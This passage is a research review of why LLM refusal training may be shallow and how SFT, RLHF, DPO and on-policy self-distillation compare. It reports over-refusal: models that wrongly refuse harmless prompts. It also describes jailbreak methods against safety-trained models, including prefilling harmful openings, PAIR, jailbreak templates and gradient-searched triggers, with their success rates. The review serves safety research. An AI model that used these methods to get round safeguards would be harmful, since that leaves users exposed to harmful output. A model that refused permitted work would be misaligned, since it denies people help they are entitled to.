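$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, except that the penalty keeps the model close to the base model instead of the SFT model that developers normally use.

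The proof follows a forecast of harm as the answer unfolds. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

Before the first token, the forecast $h_0$ is the model's average harm on this request. After the last token, the forecast equals the actual harm. In between, each token can move it up or down, but the average of the possible next forecasts always equals the current one, because a forecast that we expected to rise would already be too low. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

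Write $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ for the change that token $t$ causes. The harm of an answer is the starting forecast plus all the changes:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t$$

Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of harm. Young calls the average squared change at a position, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, the harm information of that position. It measures how much of the uncertainty about harm the token there resolves.

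The next step is to find out how much training changes the model at each position. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of expected harm as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Harm}(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make token $t$ more probable. Statisticians call it the score. Young replaces $\text{Harm}(y)$ with the sum of changes and looks at each pairing of a change with a score. If the change came before token $t$, it is already fixed when the model picks that token, and the score averages zero, so the product averages zero. If the change comes after token $t$, it averages zero whatever that token was. Only the pairings at the same position remain:

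$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The training signal at a position is thus the covariance between the choice of token and the resulting forecast. If every available token leads to the same forecast, the covariance is zero and training does not favor any of them. "Harm horizon" is Young's term for the point after which the forecast no longer changes. Beyond that point, the reward contributes nothing to the gradient, however long training runs.

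A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a model opens its answer to the burglary request with "Sure" with probability 0.2 and otherwise refuses. After "Sure", it recovers and refuses with probability 0.1, and otherwise it complies, which counts as a harm of 1. The starting forecast is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. An opening of "Sure" raises it by 0.72, to 0.9, and any other opening lowers it by 0.18, to 0. The harm information at the first position is

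$$I_1 = 0.2 \times 0.72^2 + 0.8 \times 0.18^2 = 0.1296$$

The second choice matters only if the model has written "Sure". The forecast then rises from 0.9 to 1 with probability 0.9 or falls to 0 with probability 0.1, so

$$I_2 = 0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2) = 0.018$$

Together they make 0.1476, which is also the variance of an event with probability 0.18. The opening accounts for 88% of it.

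Suppose training lowers the expected harm by adjusting the log-odds of the two choices, with equal step sizes and no KL penalty. At first, the gradient for the opening is eight times as large as the gradient for recovery. By the time the probability of "Sure" has dropped from 20% to 1%, the chance of recovering after it has risen only from 10% to about 14%. The model then gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, down from 18%, but a user who prefills "Sure" still gets a harmful answer about 86% of the time.

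If the model never recovered after "Sure", $I_2$ would be zero, and the harm horizon would fall at the first token. Training would then not teach the model to recover, even though this is the case where it most needs to learn that.

Real answers do not have such a sharp horizon. The table of supplied openings roughly shows how the forecast changes in a base model. For Llama-2-7B, the average over 330 requests starts at 0.686, then falls to 0.164 after "I cannot" and to 0.054 after "I cannot fulfill". The first two words remove much of the uncertainty, but the third still matters. Young's analysis also covers this gradual case. The gradient's size at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information there, so a position that resolves little uncertainty gets a weak signal rather than none.

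Young concludes that better optimization or more data will not extend the effect of this kind of training beyond the first few tokens, and that developers need to change the objective. Young proposes adding a penalty when the model fails to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, an idea similar to the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used.

### Why demonstrations might do the same

Young's proof doesn't cover SFT, which has no harm score and doesn't sample from the model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for SFT and DPO by another route. They start from the tendency of language models to carry on with whatever they have begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its formal version, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the next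 token of the training answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, SFT pushes up that word's raw score with a strength of 0.99. A few words later, the model may give the next word a probability of 95%, which reduces the push to 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that beyond $t_c$ the gradient of the model's predictions is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. They also show that it stays small through a fixed number of training steps, so the predictions beyond $t_c$ remain close to the base model's.

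The same reasoning applies to DPO, whose gradient is also a sum over tokens. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer as well as raising that of the refusal, but once either has begun, the base model already assigns high probability to the tokens that continue it. If an answer has started to explain how to commit a burglary, for example, the model assigns high probability to more of the explanation, and the most probable tokens get the least correction.

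The two theories explain a weak signal late in the answer differently. In Young's theory, the next token can no longer change the reward, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' theory, the model already predicts the next token well. Both reasons could apply to an RLHF model that started from SFT.

Lyu and colleagues tested their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that this supports only a soft version of the assumption, though they point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words could come next. At that level, the average push on a demonstrated token is still half its maximum, so the measured probabilities imply that learning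 late in the answer is weaker but still happens. The proof also restricts the learning rate so that the weights can't move very far, and a long or aggressive training run could exceed that limit.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue more broadly that the gradient concentrates on early tokens in all training of this kind, whether by SFT, RLHF or DPO. Their explanation is that early tokens depend on less preceding text, so the signal reaches them more directly, and that they also influence every later prediction. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

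This measurement, made on a newer model, agrees with that of Qi and colleagues, but the explanation is less convincing. A KL curve shows where two models differ, and several causes could produce the same curve. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, every token passes through the same number of layers, so it isn't obvious that the signal should fade with position. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the recovery examples used by Qi and colleagues. Training on those examples used the ordinary SFT loss, yet it made the model differ much more from its base at later tokens. If the loss itself confined learning to the first few tokens, changing the examples should not have helped so much.

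### Evidence of deeper changes

A model uses the same weights at every position in an answer, so an update that makes "I cannot" more likely at the start also changes later predictions. Training therefore cannot change only the first few tokens. Young addresses this in an appendix, where the KL divergence past the harm horizon can be above zero but the change is unrelated to harm. For example, in the middle of a harmful answer, a chat model might use different punctuation from the base model but be no more likely to stop.

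Bach and colleagues provide evidence on both sides of this. The tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which fits Young's view that the changes are incidental. But they then steered the chat model by lowering the scores of the tokens that the base model preferred at each step, in proportion to the size of the preference. This reduced the attack success rate after a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%, and changed scores on most general benchmarks by no more than a point or two.

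If the chat and base models differed only in punctuation, exaggerating the difference should not produce refusals. After those four tokens, the chat model must already have made refusal more likely than the base model did, though not likely enough for it to refuse. Four tokens is still close to the start, so the result is weaker evidence about position 50 or 100.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports measurements at those depths for DPO. The researchers measured how much training lowered the probability of each token, up to position 128, in 200 rejected answers from the test set.

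A version of DPO that introduces the training pairs in stages suppressed these tokens more strongly than the baseline method at almost every position and also resisted prefilling better.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO must leave later tokens almost unchanged. DPO's loss also covers the whole rejected answer, unlike the loss for SFT on refusals. However, a model that has become less likely to write one harmful sentence may still express the same content in other words instead of refusing. The test pairs also resembled the training data, so the suppression may be weaker for other kinds of harmful answer.

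The most direct challenge to the idea that reward-based training must be shallow comes from reasoning models. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several models of the DeepSeek-R1 family. They first used a short round of SFT on answers to 100 prompts to teach the models to assess a request's safety in their chain of thought, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. Another language model graded each response on whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer offered useful advice.

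Sun and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the base model at each token position. On safety prompts, it was high and stayed high at later tokens. It was very low throughout on general prompts, so the training hadn't changed everything the model wrote. They interpret this as a deep change in how the model handles harmful requests.

The result is compatible with Young's theory, in which the depth of training depends on what the reward measures. If a grader checks only for harmful content and an opening refusal is enough to determine the score, the tokens after the opening receive no training signal. A grader that also checks whether the final answer is useful and agrees with the reasoning can still raise or lower the score hundreds of tokens later, so training reaches further into the answer. On this reading, rewards can train an entire answer, but only if the score depends on all of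 it. Llama-2-Chat's shallow refusals might then reflect a reward model that readily gave refusals high scores, rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

The KL curve is limited evidence about safety because, as Qi and colleagues warn, KL divergence shows that predictions have changed but not whether they have become safer. Sun and colleagues trained their models to follow a fixed pattern of reasoning, and a new pattern would raise the divergence at every position even if it did nothing for safety. They also don't say whether the text they used to compare the models was harmful. If it consisted of refusals, the curve can't show how the model behaves after it has started a harmful answer.

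It is also unclear how much of the depth came from reinforcement learning, because Sun and colleagues describe no separate curve for a model trained with SFT alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score was 44.0 before training, 49.7 after SFT and 92.8 after the full method. Most of the gain in safety therefore came after SFT, and the sustained divergence may have as well. But the SFT stage used only 100 prompts, and a larger set of demonstrations with the same careful reasoning might also have produced lasting changes.

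The theories leave out other features of real training. Young treats harm as a known function, while developers use a reward model that can be wrong. A reward model that scores answers mainly by their openings could make the training shallower than true harm would require. The result that KL divergence follows harm information also assumes weak pressure toward safety, so that the model stays near its starting point. Young analyses one prompt at a time, although a model might refuse deeply on familiar prompts and only shallowly on new ones. The evidence is also narrow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety evaluation, describes it as compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but cautions that it does not show that later training affects only style.

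### The missing comparison

Even if both methods produced equally shallow refusal, one could be easier to jailbreak, because depth determines what happens after a compliant opening and not how hard it is to get that opening. Suppose two models both go back to refusing 10% of the time after beginning with "Sure", but a disguised request makes one of them begin that way 20% of the time and the other only 1% of the time. The disguise succeeds 18% of the time on the first and 0.9% on the second, while prefilling "Sure" succeeds 90% of the time on both. RLHF could have this kind of advantage if it made the model better at recognizing harmful requests, and prefilling would not reveal it.

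The shallow view's clearest prediction is therefore about prefilling. An SFT-only model and an RL-trained model with the same base should have similar KL curves, and as more harmful tokens are prefilled, they should stop refusing at about the same rate. A literature search found no study that measures KL divergence by position for such a pair.

The closest study is *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which compares three versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model: the original, one trained with SFT on safety data and one trained by on-policy distillation. At each of the first 512 positions, it measures how far each version is from the same teacher, which is the original model with an added safety prompt. All the models read the same text, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But distance from the teacher doesn't show how far training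 moved a model from the original, because two models could move equally far, one toward the teacher and the other away from it. Neither trained version learned from rewards, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning changes tokens further into an answer than imitation does.

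## The view that training on the model's own outputs is what matters

Unlike ordinary SFT, online reinforcement learning trains a model on its own fresh answers. On this view, that difference explains much of the robustness that other researchers attribute to rewards. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, by Fu and colleagues, tests the idea by comparing training on fresh answers with training on fixed ones, with no reward in either case. The argument predates chat models and comes from research on teaching machines to copy an expert.

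### How small errors compound

A program can learn to steer a car by copying recordings of a good driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. SFT trains a language model on written answers in the same way. But the driving recordings contain only situations a good driver gets into. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts toward the edge of the road, it faces a situation unlike anything in its training data, where another mistake is more likely.

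Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert $\pi^*$ meets. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

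$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, and a program that never recovers gets every later step wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, such a program averages about 2 bad steps out of 20 and about 7 out of 40, while one that recovers at once averages 0.2 and 0.4. Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show quadratic growth. One example, from 2006, is a program that learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item and must then continue from its own predictions. Language models trained with SFT have the same mismatch, called exposure bias.

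Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The program first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives by itself while the expert labels every situation it gets into with the right action. These labels go into the dataset, the program trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

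$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A good driver can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps, so $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

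The improvement therefore depends on whether the expert can recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without an assumption of this kind, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. Experiments have often favoured DAgger and similar methods over cloning, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that these experiments typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function. The experiments on refusals have the same problem.

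### From steering to refusing

For a refusal, the demonstrated answer corresponds to the expert's route. Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each token of leaving the route that the demonstrations cover. The chance that it leaves within 20 tokens is then $1 - 0.99^{20}$, about 18%. If an attack raised the chance per token to 5%, the chance within 20 tokens would be about 64%. SFT on refusals includes no examples of what to write after the model leaves the route.

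These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because most departures from the demonstrations are harmless. A model that writes "I'm unable" where the demonstration had "I can't" will still refuse. Pretraining also makes a language model far better than the steering program at handling unfamiliar situations, since it can continue almost any text plausibly. But when a response begins by complying, the plausible continuation is usually to keep complying.

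A good supervisor should recover easily, because an answer that begins with "Sure" and then refuses has done no harm. So $u$ is small if the supervisor can refuse at any point. By this argument, training on the model's own answers should help most when an attacker has already forced a compliant start, as in prefilling.

But as with RLHF, a model that already refuses makes few mistakes to correct. Suppose training samples 10,000 answers to harmful requests. A model that opens with compliance 20% of the time gets 2,000 chances to practise switching to a refusal. At a rate of 0.1% it gets 10, and at 0.001% it will probably get none. Prefilling creates the compliant opening however unlikely it has become. So on-policy sampling can widen coverage early in training, when the model makes many kinds of mistakes, and narrow it later. This obstacle is separate from Young's harm horizon, which concerns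 compliant openings that the model does write but learns nothing from when trained on a reward.

DAgger partly avoids the narrowing because it keeps the situations from every earlier round. Online reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation usually discard the model's old answers, so later updates could erode a skill that its new answers no longer use.

A model that nearly always complies has the opposite problem, because its own answers contain few refusals to learn from.

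### Refusals that a model writes for itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, looked for a way around this in reasoning models. They add an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model reasons and answers, and a guard classifier discards any unsafe results. The researchers then use SFT to train the model to give the same answers without the instruction. For harmless requests, the model answers as usual. All the training text comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the answers are the model's own but do not change as it learns.

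The theoretical case for this method is that it changes the model as little as possible. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the guard accepts one of the model's ordinary answers to a request, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of its accepted answers. For any target distribution $r$ that contains only acceptable answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

where $p$ is the starting model. If the guard accepts 20% of the answers, the first term is about 1.6, and no choice of training data can reduce it. The second term is zero only if the model learns from its own accepted answers in their original proportions. Answers from another model add to the distance. So does the refusal instruction, which is why Lee and colleagues prove an advantage over an outside teacher only when the instruction distorts the answers less than the teacher would. The theorem concerns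 how much of the model's existing behaviour survives, and says nothing about how well its refusals withstand attack.

The main safety measure averages the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of wrongful refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. Training Qwen3-8B on its own outputs reduced it from 19.6% to 4.5%. SFT on SafeChain, a dataset with the same prompts but answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, raised it to 29.4%. At first sight, these results strongly favour training on a model's own text.

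Two other results from the same paper complicate that reading. When the researchers left out the refusal instruction and trained Qwen3-8B on its own safe answers, the average was 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. Their filter kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt the model answered safely half the time had a 3% chance of passing, compared with 59% for one it answered safely 90% of the time, so the model mostly trained on what it already did. The researchers also trained two small models of similar size on each other's steered refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B improved by 14.3 percentage points from training on Qwen3-1.7B's answers, compared with 8.0 points from its own. But Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after it trained on the other model's text. These results suggest that training on a model's own text mainly preserves its other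 abilities, and that safety depends more on what the answers contain.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO and with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes new answers and a frozen copy of it, given the refusal instruction, scores every token. They ran these comparisons only on Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest model.

| Method | Text for training | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
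|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | Own, fixed | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | Own, fixed | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |
| GRPO | Own, fresh | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Own, fresh | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

GRPO used both fresh answers and a reward, yet it had the worst safety average of the four trained versions. The comparison was not quite even, because the other methods all used the refusal instruction, while GRPO relied on sampling refusals from a model that complied with most harmful requests. Still, imitation clearly beat reinforcement learning on safety in this case. ThinkSafe and on-policy self-distillation, which used the most similar information, differed by less than a percentage point. On this model, then, fresh answers added little to safety and took about twelve times as long.

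All of this training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The same guard model, Llama Guard, filtered the training data and judged the harmful answers. One of the benchmarks, WildJailbreak, contains adversarial prompts, but the paper's main tests include no attacker that adapts to the model.

### Fixed answers against fresh ones

Fu and colleagues made a larger comparison in May 2026. Their method, OPSA, is a form of on-policy self-distillation. The model being trained, the student, answers a request. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, receives the same request and the student's partial answer, along with a hidden instruction. For harmful requests the instruction is to refuse, and for harmless ones it is to help. At every token, the loss measures the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token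 predictions. If the student has begun to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's prediction shows how to continue from that point, much like DAgger's expert.

The researchers compared OPSA with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe. Both methods used prompts from SafeChain and trained all the weights of three Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-R1 distillations. The composite safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for wrongful refusals. OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on average, with gains ranging from 0.30 points on Qwen3-8B to 8.85 on R1-Distill-1.5B. Its average reasoning score was also 3.04 points higher.

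Some trade-offs don't show in the composite score. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA gave harmful answers slightly more often than ThinkSafe (1.9% against 1.1%) and scored higher only because it wrongly refused less often. On Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 3.9%, while wrongful refusals rose from 4.6% to 11.9%.

Fu and colleagues then attacked the models with 159 harmful requests. The table gives the mean ASR after ThinkSafe and then after OPSA.

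| Model | Human-written jailbreaks | Prefilling | Persuasion | Iterative attacker (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.8 → 9.9 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 5.0 → 6.1 | 25.8 → 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.5 → 12.6 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 6.6 → 2.3 | 22.0 → 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.1 → 31.5 | 14.3 → 3.6 | 9.6 → 9.6 | 34.8 → 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.8 → 20.9 | 8.2 → 0.4 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 18.0 → 20.5 |

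OPSA did better in 13 of the 20 cells, worse in six, and the same in one. Resistance to prefilling improved on every model, as expected from the argument about exposure bias. PAIR attacks succeeded more often on three of the five models. With 159 requests and one training run per model, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but the rise from 10.8% to 20.9% for human-written jailbreaks on R1-Distill-8B is less likely to be.

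This uneven pattern makes sense if fresh sampling mainly exposes a model to more kinds of answer. The requests come from a fixed file under either method. A student that starts to comply during training can practice stopping, but it can't learn to recognize kinds of disguised request that aren't in the file. PAIR changes the request, so there is less reason to expect on-policy training to help against it.

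The worst-case results are similar. The human-written attack used 113 templates with three answers to each, or 339 attempts per request. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA reduced the share of requests that at least one attempt broke from 90.6% to 61.6%, although it lowered the mean ASR by only 0.7 points. On each of the other four models, that share was still at least 96% after OPSA.

### Where the improvement came from

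The experiment shows that a model can become much more resistant to prefilling without any reward. It doesn't show that fresh answers were the cause, because OPSA changed the loss along with the sampling. At each step, ThinkSafe's loss depends only on the probability of the token that appears in the training answer, while OPSA's loss compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which gives the student more information.

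A fairer test would apply the same full comparison to a fixed set of the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues did something close to this in their "ThinkSafe + KL" version. They kept the fixed text and changed only the loss on harmless requests, replacing it with a comparison of full predictions. The safety average improved by 3.3 points and overtook that of on-policy self-distillation. They tested this on one small model, and the new loss did not apply to refusals. But the result shows that changing the loss alone can produce a gain about as large as the one Fu and colleagues found.

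The hidden instruction matters even more. Fu and colleagues used a language model to help write 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. On Qwen3-0.6B, a weak instruction did this for 11% of requests and the strongest for 77.5%. In small training runs, OPSA reached an average composite score of 64.2 with the weak instruction and 84.4 with the strong one. The 20-point difference is five times OPSA's average gain over ThinkSafe. The strong instruction forbids partial help and academic discussion, while ThinkSafe's original instruction only says that the request is harmful and should be refused. The paper does not make clear which instruction its ThinkSafe baseline used. If it used the milder one, some of OPSA's advantage came from the stricter instruction.

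OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe held when the researchers varied the training data. OPSA beat ThinkSafe at every dataset size they tried on two models, from 10% of the prompts to all of them. It also did better in 46 of 48 combinations of the number of harmful prompts and the proportion of harmless ones.

The results are also relevant to the view that safety training is shallow. On Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher and the untrained student differed most within the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about 30. The largest differences were on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". OPSA therefore made most of its corrections near the start. It still improved most consistently against prefilling, although corrections concentrated near the start might seem likely to leave a model open to that attack.

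The starting models may explain this. Before training, they gave harmful answers to between 36% and 88% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Many of the student's answers early in training must therefore have begun by complying, and the teacher's corrections a few tokens later taught it to switch to refusing. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to direct requests in the tests by Qi and colleagues. It would rarely have needed this correction, so OPSA might do much less for a model like that.

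The prefilling test was also mild. Fu and colleagues started the model's chain of thought with one sentence saying it was willing to help, and judged only the final answer. The model could reason for thousands of tokens after that sentence and still refuse. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers in only 13.0% of these attempts even before the extra safety training. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, supplied up to 40 tokens of the harmful answer itself. OPSA's low ASRs show that a bad first thought no longer determines the final answer, but a model could pass this test and still fail to stop halfway through writing harmful instructions.

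### When the teacher cannot recover either

DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes. In self-distillation the expert is the teacher, another copy of the same model, and it also tends to continue whatever text it is given. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an untrained student begin answers to harmful requests and the teacher finish them under the hidden instruction. The share of answers that were safe, the "teacher rescue rate", fell steeply as the student's part grew longer.

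In DAgger's terms, $u$ grows with the length of the bad opening. The student may write many harmful continuations, but beyond some point the teacher's predictions no longer lead back to a refusal, so imitating them helps little. Exploration is therefore limited both by how often the student goes wrong and by how far it can go before the teacher also goes wrong.

Liu and colleagues respond by limiting the length of the student's answers. The limit starts at 128 tokens and rises to 256 or 1,024 once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of answers of that length. In their run, it reached 1,024 after 50 steps, because the student had become safer and there was less to rescue. An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B compared this adaptive schedule with fixed limits. The average defence rate, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, was 80.3% with a limit of 32 tokens, 85.1% with 512, 82.8% with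 1,024 and 86.1% with the adaptive schedule. The differences are small, but they suggest training on more of the model's own text eventually stops helping.

The full method, EOPSA, also ignores most tokens. It trains only on the roughly 2% where the teacher's most likely token differs from the student's in a way that concerns safety, such as when the teacher turns from carrying out the task to questioning it. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on the few tokens where the teacher began to question the user's intent gave a defence rate of 89.3%, compared with 83.5% for training on all tokens. Much of what a student learns from its own answers may therefore be the teacher's style, which has no bearing on safety.

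Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, built a teacher that should find recovery easier. They added a fixed vector associated with refusal to its internal activity at every token, so it keeps pushing toward refusal whatever the student has written so far. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, so the researchers restricted the loss to 50 tokens typical of refusals and trained on 100 harmful requests. Average ASR fell from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B, for which they used a learning rate ten times lower. The results show that the method can work with little training data, but the main comparison has no SFT baseline and no adaptive attacks, so it provides little evidence on whether on-policy text is better than demonstrations.

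### Further comparisons with imitation

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, did include an SFT baseline, on models that do not write a chain of thought. In their method, the teacher model is given a written safety policy that the student is not shown, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on fresh answers. The SFT models learned from safe answers that an outside model wrote under the same policy. A third group of models learned through GRPO, with a reward model that had access to the policy.

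On-policy distillation had the lowest share of harmful answers on all three models, averaged over four benchmarks: 4.7% against 5.6% for SFT on Llama-3.2-3B, 7.0% against 8.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 3.0% against 3.7% on Qwen2.5-14B. GRPO was between the two on every model, though it was nearly level with SFT on Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, 19% to 32% of answers were harmful, so all three methods removed most of them. But on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, SFT did better than on-policy distillation on two of the three models.

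The methods differed much more in their effects on harmless requests. In one benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the 3-billion-parameter SFT model answered 73%, while the model trained with on-policy distillation answered 90%. The SFT model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics also fell. The outside model's text may have caused this damage, since the SFT baseline differed both in who wrote the answers and in whether they stayed fixed. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on a fixed set of its own answers, which would have separated the effects of these two differences.

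*EOPSA* covers more methods. The table shows each one's average defence rate, followed by its rate of wrongful refusals.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's answers (STAR-1) | 88.3 / 22.8 | 92.8 / 13.2 | 92.0 / 29.2 |
| SFT on its own fixed answers (ThinkSafe) | 79.5 / 2.6 | 93.0 / 2.8 | 70.4 / 4.2 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 | 95.1 / 7.4 | 85.4 / 8.2 |
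| Plain on-policy self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 | 94.2 / 4.0 | 75.6 / 5.4 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 | 96.7 / 6.4 | 93.4 / 12.6 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 | 98.1 / 6.2 | 96.1 / 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues ran STAR-1, ThinkSafe and OPSA with their official settings, so those rows differ in the amount of data and training as well as in method. GRPO and plain self-distillation are easier to compare because they had similar budgets and both trained on answers sampled from the current model. GRPO defended about as well as self-distillation on the Qwen models and almost 10 points better on R1-Distill-7B, but it wrongly refused more often on all three. Lee and colleagues had found that self-distillation did clearly better on their smaller model. So when both methods sample from the current model, neither the reward nor the teacher has a consistent advantage.

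The results for triggers found by search fit this view least well. Liu and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find token strings that would make Qwen3-4B begin a harmful answer without reasoning first. Across 100 requests, the model withstood 79% of these attacks before any extra training, 88% after ThinkSafe, 83% after EOPSA, 63% after OPSA and 55% after STAR-1. The 25-point gap between ThinkSafe and OPSA is too large to be chance, though the 5-point gap between ThinkSafe and EOPSA could be.

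Exposure bias may explain why fresh sampling gave no advantage here, but it cannot explain why OPSA did so much worse than ThinkSafe. A model that always starts with a chain of thought never samples an answer that skips it, so on-policy training gives it no practice at answering without one. ThinkSafe's fixed answers don't provide that practice either. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe against iterative attackers. The model withstood 98% of PAIR's attacks after OPSA and 95% after ThinkSafe.

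## The view that better demonstrations close the gap

A model that trains on its own answers sometimes begins to comply and can then practise switching to a refusal. Developers can also include examples of this switch in a fixed set of demonstrations. Supporters of better data argue more broadly that SFT models look brittle because the usual refusal dataset is small and repetitive and contains no attacks. They say better examples would make the models sturdier without rewards or newly sampled answers.

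### What a few hundred refusals achieve

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an open dataset of safety demonstrations for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* because none existed at the time. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and answer them safely. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 general instructions. Without safety data, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially, with no clear loss of general ability.

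The models also picked up accidental features of the data. Models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was wrongly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to get past the safety training.

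### Teaching a model to turn back

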